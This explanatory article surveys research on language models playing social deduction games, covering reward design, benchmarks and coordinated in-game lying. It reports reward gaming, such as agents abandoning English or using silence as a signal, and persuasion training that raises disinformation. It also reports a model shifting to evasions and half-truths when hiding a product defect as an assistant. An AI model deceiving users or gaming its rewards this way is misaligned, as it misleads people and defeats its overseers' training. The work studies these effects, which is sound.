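The players run on RWKV, a small open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. One player's record of a game can reach tens of thousands of tokens, and RWKV does not need more computation per token as the record gets longer.

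The simplest way to train such a model is to reward it for winning. Sarkar and colleagues tried this, with small extra rewards for completing tasks, but it is hard to judge any one message from a win or loss. A crewmate can lose after voting correctly, or win despite a wrong vote because the others outvote him.

### Scoring what players hear and say

For more frequent feedback, the game asks each living good player whom it would vote for, both before the first message of a discussion and after every message. It records the probability that the model gives to each name. The answers don't affect the game, but they supply two training signals.

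The listening signal is a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

L = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is the true imposter, τ is everything the player has seen and heard, and π(q | τ) is the probability the player gives q. The loss is zero if the player is certain and right, and grows without limit as this probability falls towards zero. The game's state includes the imposter's identity, so nobody has to label anything.

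The speaking signal is a reward for the player who has just spoken. It adds up the living good players' beliefs in the true imposter and measures how much the total has changed since the last time the game asked:

Bₜ = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ)

reward = Bₜ − Bₜ′

Suppose Red is the imposter and Yellow says, "I saw Red leaving the room with the body." Three other crewmates hear this, and Yellow's own belief stays the same.

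| Listener | Belief in Red before | Belief in Red after | Listening loss before | Listening loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Pink | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.73 | 2.12 |

Yellow's reward is 1.5 − 0.9, or 0.6. If the next speaker repeats the accusation and nobody's belief changes, that speaker earns nothing. If Red then persuades the group that Yellow is the imposter and the total falls back to 0.9, Red earns 0.6, because the imposter's speaking reward has the opposite sign.

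The two signals depend on each other. A reward for changing listeners' beliefs is useless if the listeners respond to messages at random, and the listening loss trains them to respond sensibly.

### What the training achieved

Sarkar and colleagues compared their methods in games played on a two-by-two grid, with five players and four tasks for each good player. Without training, the good team won less than 20% of games, even with a seven-billion-parameter version of RWKV. Training with rewards for winning and completing tasks raised the win rate significantly. Adding the listening loss raised it a good deal further, and agents trained with the full method won about twice as often as those trained with those rewards alone.

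The speaking reward contributed only a small part of this. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that better listening had already improved the players' speech, because the model tends to state its suspicions anyway and they were now more accurate. The reward's exact contribution is unclear because the researchers also gave the listening loss 30 times as much weight in that version to keep training stable.

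The results also do not show how much of the improvement came from conversation. The listening loss teaches a player to draw conclusions from both what it saw and what it heard. In a separate test, Sarkar and colleagues trained models with this loss alone, on games in which the players moved at random and the untrained model supplied the chat. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in naming the imposter rose from 20% to 62%. The untrained model's chat was mostly unfocused role-play, so the improvement probably came largely from interpreting observations. The study did not include a comparison with silent players, which would have settled the question.

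Sarkar and colleagues also trained imposters to beat the good team, training each side in turn against the other's latest version. The good team's win rate still settled between 0.51 and 0.56 in three runs. The imposters learned to imitate the way good players talked and to accuse someone else. This sometimes worked because good players who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever claims they heard.

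### How the training went wrong

In early attempts, the players stopped speaking English. After a few rounds of training they produced random tokens during discussions, and their play stopped improving. Winning gives a model no particular reason to keep to English, so Sarkar and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the original model:

penalty = 0.05 × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π(a) is the probability the trained model gives its choice a, and π₀(a) is the probability the original model would have given it. If the trained model produces a piece of gibberish with probability 0.1 and the original would have done so with probability 0.001, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23, which is substantial when a win is worth 1. The weight needed careful tuning because every model trained with too low a value drifted out of English.

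Another failure gave the good players nearly perfect results. When they all learned at the same time, they sometimes stopped talking and output blank lines on their turns. The imposter had not learned to do this, so it was the only one to speak, and the others voted it out. In other runs, the good players all waited in the starting room and either saw the murder or voted out whoever left.

The silence worked like the passphrase that Carminati and colleagues ruled out in their theory of hidden-role games. The good players could use it to identify the imposter only because he had settled on his behaviour before they agreed on theirs. It would have failed if the imposter had also kept quiet, or if a good player had never learned the rule.

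Sarkar and colleagues therefore included one crewmate trained only with the listening loss, and froze it so that it kept talking whatever the others did. Voting out whoever spoke was no longer a good strategy, because it could eject this crewmate instead of the imposter.

The players also began to say the names of game actions during discussions, because reinforcement learning had made the tokens for actions more probable in all contexts. The remedy was to also train the model to predict the next description that the game would show the player, which preserved its general ability to write.

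As a side effect, this task made the players' messages resemble the game's own descriptions. For example, a player would say "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room. Such a message looks like evidence and can work as evidence, but some of this apparent skill in argument may just be a habit of repeating the kind of text the model had practised predicting.

### Choosing between statements that a language model writes

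Drifting out of English is impossible if an unmodified language model writes every message. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, used this design for seven-player Werewolf, before some of them built the agent that applies CFR to groups of similar statements. Their agent chooses what to say in three steps:

1. The language model sorts what it has read into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and guesses each player's role.
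2. It writes three possible statements, one at a time, with instructions to make each one strategically different from those before it.
3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one of the three.

The network learned by playing with and against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, and six characters created with prompts, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser. In one game, the agent was a werewolf and spoke last before a vote. Nobody had claimed to be the Seer, so it claimed the role and accused an innocent player, and nobody had a turn left to contradict it.

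The agent played about as well as people did. In games with six humans, it won 36% of the time as a good player and 67% as a werewolf, compared with 38% and 66% for a seventh human. A language model without the network won 29% and 54%. Each figure comes from 100 games, so differences of a few points could be luck.

Most of the network's benefit came from choosing votes and night actions. Against the full agent, using the network for those moves raised the win rate from 22% to 28% as the good team and from 61% to 66% as the werewolves. Also using it for statements added only two points for the good team and four for the werewolves, which is within the margin of error. Xu and colleagues suggest that statements may matter more for werewolves because good players can be honest.

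However, speaking at all mattered far more than picking the best way to say something. When the good team's agents stayed silent throughout, their win rate fell from 30% to 6%. This is one of the clearest measurements of how much conversation helps a good team, though it applies to a team that is silent while its opponents keep talking. The silence also prevented the team's Seer from reporting what he had found.

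### Learning from wins alone

Sarkar and colleagues added their two signals because winning alone seemed too weak a signal. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that winning can be enough if the model learns to play better before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on Werewolf and two word games with secret roles. It first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, taking only the winners' turns, then learned from its own wins and losses against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google.

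The table shows how often it beat Gemma on those three games and on three others it had not trained on, including The Resistance, which Avalon is based on.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Given a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

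The best prompting method, the strategy guide, added about six points on average. Imitation produced roughly half the improvement on the training games but almost none of the improvement on new ones.

The 54.4% figure is favourable because He and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the best results on the new games. When they repeated the training, the win rate on new games had fallen back to 38.1% by the same point. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 45.8%, and all ten finished above 39.7%, so a gain of about six points is more typical.

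Other researchers had less success training on wins alone. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, a model's win rate in Werewolf rose to 88% during training and then fell to 38%. The imitation stage used by He and colleagues may explain some of the difference, since their model could already play sensibly before it had to learn from results. They also played each deal eight times and compared the outcomes, which reduced the effect of lucky roles.

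Frozen teammates gave the most reliable results, as they did for Sarkar and colleagues. When one model controlled both teams and learned from every seat, training collapsed after about 90 steps, and the model wrote until it reached its length limit. Training a whole team together against Gemma worked as well on the training games but reached only about 47% on the new ones.

The trained good players used the chat largely to coordinate their votes. In Werewolf, all the good players voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 after imitation alone, and they won 36 of those 37. They often coordinated by repeating each other. In one game, the Seer said it was suspicious that two players were targeting Shirley, and proposed voting for those two. The other three good players repeated this word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name, and the four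 voted out a werewolf.

Repeating another player's speech adds no evidence, but it shows the others how the speaker will vote, which is valuable when everyone votes at once. It also makes the group depend on the first speaker being right. In Chameleon, one of the new games, the evil player repeated a good player's mistaken accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player.

### Informing and persuading

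The good players in Sarkar and colleagues' games also made up evidence, saying whatever was most likely to get the others to eject the imposter. In one sample discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green says that the body is in room (1,0) and that Red killed Blue, although Blue is alive and speaks next. The group ejects Red, who is the imposter.

Green seems to be confused rather than deliberately deceptive, and Sarkar and colleagues say that small models' poor memory may be the cause. But the speaking reward would not have discouraged a deliberate lie, because it measures only whether listeners move towards the right conclusion, not whether the reasons they hear are true.

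It also encourages speakers to exaggerate. Suppose Yellow has three suspects and thinks Red is the imposter with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. By inventing a sighting, Yellow could raise the listeners' total belief in Red by 0.6 and lower their total belief in each of the others by 0.3. His expected reward is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.06. A lie that shifted beliefs twice as far would double the expected reward, even though Red is probably innocent.

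A reward based, like the listening loss, on the logarithm of the listeners' beliefs would remove this incentive. If the listeners knew nothing that Yellow didn't, his expected reward would be highest when they ended up exactly as confident as he was. Exaggeration can help a group that has to agree on one suspect before it votes, though it does harm when it overrides a listener who saw something the speaker did not.

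At least Sarkar and colleagues' reward pays good players only for moving others towards the truth. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, trained a model with a reward that has no such condition. Before an agent speaks, a language model lists three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it would not. A smaller model rewrites the agent's draft, and its reward is

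R = Σ log P(wanted reply) − Σ log P(unwanted reply)

where another language model, standing in for the next player, estimates the probabilities.

The rewriting changes only what an agent says, so its effect on win rates measures the value of wording unusually directly. Zhang and colleagues added it to two existing agents in each of three games (Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf). On average, it raised the agents' win rates by 3.2 percentage points when they played good roles and by 6.7 points when they played evil ones. The largest gain was for an evil agent in Avalon, whose win rate rose from 16.0% to 30.9%. The results varied a lot between agents, but they fit the idea that a reward for influence is most useful to players who need to mislead.

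Listeners tend to believe players they trust, even when those players are evil. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 open models read Werewolf games from a good player's position and reported how each accusation changed their suspicions, on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was good and 0.96 if the accuser was evil. A change in belief is therefore a poor measure of how informative an accusation was. The larger models, however, resisted accusations from evil players they already distrusted.

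Sarkar and colleagues' listening loss should make players less gullible, because it penalises them for believing a false accusation. But it may not teach them to reject invented evidence, because if good players invent evidence mostly against the real imposter, a listener who believes them will usually be right.

Persuasion without good judgement can also hurt the persuader's own team. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that Qwen3-4B won 21% of its Werewolf games as the good team with ordinary prompts. It won 12% with an added instruction to plan how to influence the other players, and 34% with a further instruction to work out their roles.

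Rewarding persuasion may favor the truth more when an opponent can reply. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to convince a judge of an answer to a question about a story that the judge could not read. When two models debated opposite answers, training them to win made the judge's decisions about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. Among Us players can also answer each other, which gives some protection against misleading arguments. But one side of a debate always argues for the correct answer, while a group of players may accuse only innocent people.

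The same conflict between persuasion and accuracy appears outside games. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) tested 19 language models on political issues with 76,977 participants. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained models to win over simulated voters, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deceptive behaviour appeared even when the models were told to stay truthful.

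In Among Us, researchers could penalize any claim that contradicts the game's record, but results from He and colleagues suggest that agents might respond by deceiving in ways that no record can expose. As their evil players trained, the share of speeches containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%, while the share accusing somebody they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. The model changed in a similar way when it acted as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a product defect. Between the end of imitation and the end of reinforcement learning, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, but evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%, and the model was no more likely to tell the truth.

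## Blood on the Clocktower: teams of language models lying and reasoning in conversation

Most of the agents that learned Among Us and Werewolf through reinforcement learning ran on small models. The strongest models of late 2026 can play a much more complicated game, Blood on the Clocktower, without training for it. Teams of these models have agreed on a lie in private and kept it up until they won. Their opponents examined the evidence and still trusted the wrong player.

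### A game in which honest players can be wrong

Blood on the Clocktower alternates between night and day like Mafia, but the evil team has a leader, the Demon, who does the killing. The good team wins by voting to execute the Demon, and the evil team wins if the Demon outlasts nearly everyone else.

Unlike in Mafia, every role is different and most have a power, so most good players have something to report. The Investigator learns who some of the evil players might be, and the Undertaker learns the role of anyone the town executes. Players can whisper to each other in private, and dead players can still talk.

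However, an honest report may be false. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, which describes a contest between models, gives the example of the Fortune Teller, who picks two players each night and learns whether either is the Demon. One player is secretly the Red Herring, who looks like the Demon to the Fortune Teller for the whole game. Players who are drunk or poisoned also get wrong information. Two players who contradict each other can therefore both be honest, unlike rival Seers in Werewolf, and a liar whose story is shown to be false can say he must have been poisoned.

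### Patel's benchmark

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games between language models. Patel, a podcast host, spent about $20,000 running them. In each game, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team.

Patel ranked the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula predicts that he will win this share of their games:

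1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It finished about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Under the formula, that gap corresponds to a 92% win rate. Patel takes this as a sign that models have become much better at coordinating with each other and staying coherent over a long game.

### A true accusation from a liar

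In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper was the Demon. Alex, one of Harper's partners, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team whether or not he is alive.

1. Harper claims to be the Investigator.
2. Alex suggests in a whisper that Harper accuse him. "I'm expendable," he explains, especially if an Undertaker can confirm his role and make Harper look honest.
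3. Harper accuses Alex, and the town executes him.
4. The Undertaker, a good player, learns that Alex was the Baron. He tells everyone, adding that Harper's information must have been real.
5. Harper becomes the most trusted player at the table and keeps killing at night until the evil team wins.

The Undertaker had checked Harper's accusation and was right about Alex, but he wrongly concluded that Harper had used the Investigator's power to identify Alex. Evil players know their partners from the start, so Harper could make a true accusation at any time without that power.

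The more often a Demon would give up a partner, the less the confirmation should have helped Harper. As an invented example, suppose the town thinks Harper is equally likely to be good or evil, and that a real Investigator in his position would have accused Alex with probability 0.6. If the town thinks a Demon would have done so with probability 0.03, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the town's belief that Harper is good rises to 95%. But a Demon loses little by giving up the Baron, so that probability may be higher. If it is 0.3, the ratio is only 2 and the belief rises to 67%.

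The following nights should have made the town more suspicious, because a Demon has good reason to kill a player everyone trusts. Suppose a real Investigator would survive each night with probability 0.6, while the Demon, who chooses the victims, always survives.

| Chance that a Demon would accuse his Baron | Belief that Harper is good after the Undertaker's report | Belief after three more nights |
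|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 81% |
| 30% | 67% | 30% |

With the more realistic view of the Baron, Harper should have been a suspect by then.

GPT-6 Astra worked out what it could gain by accusing a partner and predicted which good player would vouch for the result. Harper needed little eloquence to carry out the plan, only one plausible claim and one accusation, because the Undertaker did the rest of the persuading.

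In another game that Patel describes, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 the good team. The good team included the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose at once. The town had correctly identified the Demon and was about to execute him. One of his partners held a role that would make her the new Demon if he died, so she joined the attack on him and proposed a test. She argued that if the game continued after his death, the town had been misled and should execute the player claiming to be the Saint next. The Saint accepted this as a "fair deal".

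The test left out the possibility that the dead player had been the Demon and somebody had inherited the role. The game would also continue in that case, and the Saint would be innocent. The partner's argument worked by giving the town a rule for interpreting evidence it did not have yet. A player who knew the roles could have objected without catching her in a false statement about the past. Inheritance is a realistic possibility, since Clocktower Radio counts 137 cases of it in 1,560 games between models. It also counts 71 executions of Saints.

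Patel also sees limits in how well current models plan and reason over a long game. In these two games, the good players' particular weakness was that they settled on one explanation of an event without looking for another that fitted equally well.

### What the ratings measure

Using copies of one model makes teams easy to compare, but the copies tend to have the same blind spots. If the Undertaker's argument convinces one of them, it will probably convince the others. A group of different models, or of people, would be more likely to include a player who asked how Harper knew. Using copies also helps the evil team, because each evil player can predict what its partners will do with a hint.

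Copies of the same model may also recognise their teammates by writing style, as GRAIL's agents may have done. Using different models on the same team would remove this clue.

The ratings come only from games between models, whereas GRAIL also played against student volunteers. Each rating also reflects overall success at winning, which depends on using powers well, choosing whom to kill, working out roles and talking. Patel's ranking has no silent teams for comparison, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the talking contributed.

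Clocktower Radio offers an independent check on the ranking. It also assigns one model to each team, in eight-player games, and runs every deal twice with the teams swapped so that neither model benefits from better roles. The table shows some of its results from mid-May 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra came out. An average model has a rating of 1500.

| Model | Rating and margin of error | Won as good | Won as evil |
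|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1691 ± 62 | 81% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 ± 77 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning setting | 1681 ± 53 | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1218 ± 93 | 13% | 37% |

The two rankings place GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of Patel's results, puts GPT-6 Astra 580 points above GPT-5.4. That would leave GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6, whereas Clocktower Radio puts it 64 points above. That lead is within Clocktower Radio's margin of error, so chance could explain some of the disagreement. The rest may come from how each contest prompts the models and manages their memory. For example, Clocktower Radio makes them compress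 the history of the game into short notes to imitate imperfect human memory.

Small samples also make the top places unstable. At the start of May, Kimi K2.6 ranked first on Clocktower Radio after 34 pairs of games, having won 74% of its games as evil. Within two weeks that figure had fallen to 62% and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had taken the lead. Some early results may also be wrong, because Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* lists an error, fixed in late April, that ended some games incorrectly when the Saint or another role was poisoned. These problems cast little doubt on a gap as large as 430 points, but they are a reason to ignore small gaps.

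Errors distorted the results more seriously in a much larger competition, described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), where 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. The agents played 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Mafia. A few agents broke the rules so often that others could rise in the rankings partly by surviving their opponents' mistakes. The organisers therefore warn against treating the Secret Mafia rankings as a measure of strategic skill. In the division for small models, many agents had trouble making legal moves, rather than with language or judgement. Clocktower Radio mostly avoids this problem by offering each model only currently valid actions.

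### Talking compared with silence

A better way to measure the value of conversation is to remove it and keep everything else the same. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) does this with 7,416 games of Mafia among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In some games, each player wrote one public statement a day, all at the same time. In others, players spoke in turn after reading the earlier statements, and in others they said nothing. Players always voted at the same time, and everyone could see afterwards who had voted for whom.

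Huang and Xiao compared each day's elimination with a blind vote. If m of the n surviving players are evil, a blind vote hits an evil player with probability m/n. They then estimated θ, the group's advantage over blind voting, from

log-odds of a hit = log-odds of m/n + θ

A θ of zero means the group votes no better than chance. At +1, its odds of picking an evil player are 2.7 times those of a random vote.

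Simultaneous talk beat silence in all nine combinations of group size (8 to 46 players) and number of evil players. The gain in θ was between 0.35 and 1.05. With 46 players, five of them evil, it was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.81), which nearly doubles the odds of a hit. This small advantage adds up over many days, and the good team won 70% of those games with talk and 29% in silence. The talking and silent groups were dealt the same roles, so this is unusually clean evidence that conversation helps.

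Speaking in turn removed most of the benefit and clearly beat silence in only three of the nine combinations. The table shows what changed. In the simultaneous games, the "first speaker" is the player the program happened to list first.

| | Simultaneous statements | Statements in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Days when at least 75% of votes went to one player | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| How often those votes hit an evil player, compared with chance | 2.53 times | 1.08 times |
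| Later statements that named the first speaker | 18% | 49% |
| How often the group eliminated the first speaker, compared with chance | 1.00 times | 1.66 times |

The groups agreed equally often in both versions, but agreement was informative only when the players had formed their views separately. When they spoke in turn, they often discussed whoever had gone first, who was usually a good player. The comparison puts turn-taking at a disadvantage, because each player spoke only once a day and an accused first speaker had to wait until the next day to reply, which they would not have to do in ordinary conversation.

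Much of the early benefit of simultaneous talk came from players claiming to be ordinary citizens, which should be worthless in theory. In the groups' first games, 91% of the good players' opening statements included this claim, compared with 30% of the evil players'. In a game of 16 players, three of them evil, a player who doesn't make the claim is therefore evil with probability (3 × 0.70)/(3 × 0.70 + 13 × 0.09), or 64%, up from 19%. The groups' first vote hit an evil player in 13 of 23 games, whereas random voting would have done so in about four. Speaking in turn spoiled this clue because the evil players copied the claim. Only 2% of them claimed to be citizens if nobody had done so yet, but 39% did after hearing three such claims.

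The clue also disappeared as the agents gained experience. After each game, they rewrote their private strategy notes and took them into the next one. By the second and third games, only 21% of good players were claiming to be citizens, and the share later settled at 13%. The clue disappeared because good players stopped making the claim, not because evil players learned to imitate them, and silence about one's role no longer looked suspicious. The accuracy of first-day votes fell from 3.0 times chance to 1.2 times.

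Huang and Xiao then had groups of 16 play the same deals with either blank notes or notes from sixty earlier games. With blank notes, the good team won 31 of 40 games. All six sets of notes from earlier games made players less likely to claim to be citizens, and five clearly made the group worse at finding evil players. This may be because the agents learned to protect themselves at their team's expense. Evil players were more likely to kill good players who had claimed to be citizens, and the warning that "analysts get killed" spread from 28% to 73% of the notes in groups that talked simultaneously. Detectives who announced themselves died the following night in 40 of 46 cases. Evil players evidently go after those the town has reason to trust, so Harper's long survival should have counted against him.

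More talk did not always help the good team. In games with 70 players, each of whom could read only eight statements a day, the team won 10 of 40 games with talk and 16 of 40 in silence.

All these results come from one small model with its extended reasoning turned off. Stronger models might not copy each other so readily or give themselves away so easily at the start. When Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, played the evil team in 30 games, the good team's win rate fell by 22 percentage points, though with a confidence interval from 2 to 42.

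### Whether models lie better than people

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 games among people. The GPT-4o players could speak at any time. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcript of each game up to the end of each day, without being told anyone's role, and predicted which two players were evil.

| Result of the reading | Model games | Human games |
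|---|---|---|
| At least one evil player found | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both evil players found | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The evidence is weak for Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive more effectively than people. The percentages come from 198 readings of 63 games. Even if each reading had been a separate game, the 6-point gap in the first row would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the repeated readings make the uncertainty larger. By the fourth day the result had reversed, with at least one evil player found in 78% of model games and 62.5% of human ones, though only 17 games lasted that long.

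The model conversations were also much longer than the human ones. Model players wrote an average of 110 words per message, compared with six for people, which makes roughly 29,500 words per model game and 430 per human game. GPT-4-Turbo may have missed the evil models because they lied well, or because it lost track of the evidence in a transcript almost 70 times as long. It also used the votes, so its accuracy depends on more than how well the players lied.

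In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive models do best in these games. They used a questionnaire about everyday decisions, negotiation and similar situations to place each model on a scale from compliant (inclined to accommodate others) to persuasive. Each model then played 72 games of eight-player Werewolf.

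The more persuasive models won between 40% and 51% of their games, and the more compliant ones between 54% and 57%. Each model played 72 games, so the closest models in the two groups were only two wins apart. The difference was larger in a second test, where compliant models playing as werewolves won 18 of 40 games across two arrangements, and persuasive models in the same role won four of 40 across two others. He and colleagues suggest that a compliant liar attracts less attention.

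The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the models differ in much more than their questionnaire scores. Some may be better werewolves because they reason better. The questionnaire also records a model's answers about what it would do, not how often it persuades anyone.

He and colleagues then put one person into a game with seven models. The good team won seven of ten games when the human was on its side. When the human was a werewolf, the werewolves won eight of ten, compared with nine of 20 in the matching games without people. Ten games are too few to show that people deceive models better than other models do, but the results don't support the idea that models have become better liars than people.

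### Fluency or judgement

Fluent language is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. If it were, they should differ most as evil players, who have to invent a story and defend it. Blanco reports that in Patel's benchmark, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level in that role. OpenAI's lead came from the good role, where its models showed more of the scepticism towards isolated evidence that the Undertaker lacked.

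Clocktower Radio's results suggest the same, though less clearly. Across its 27 models, win rates ranged from 13% to 83% for good teams and from 17% to 63% for evil ones. DeepSeek V3.2 deceived well enough to win 37% of its games as evil but won only 13% as good. Among the eight highest-rated models, however, win rates varied by about the same amount in both roles.

A change to Clocktower Radio's prompts gives more direct evidence. The developer began requiring models to show that they had considered several possible versions of the game before acting. Performance improved significantly for all models, including those that already reason at length before answering. The instruction made them look for a second explanation, such as a Demon who accuses his own partner, but gave them no advice about speaking. Better phrasing seems to matter less, at least among models, since rewording speeches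 changed few votes in the Werewolf games between DeepSeek agents.

A liar also needs good judgement. Alex's sacrifice worked because he predicted what the Undertaker would learn and how the town would interpret it. An evil team's win rate therefore depends on how easily its opponents are fooled as well as on its own skill, and two models that look equally good at lying may only have faced gullible opponents.

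Language could still be a difficulty in games with human players. Players who type six words at a time leave most of their meaning unstated, and experienced ones use jargon. Patel's models receive messages only from other models, which explain their suspicions at length. A model that has learned to discount a detailed argument may still be unable to interpret a person who types "idk, seems off" and votes.
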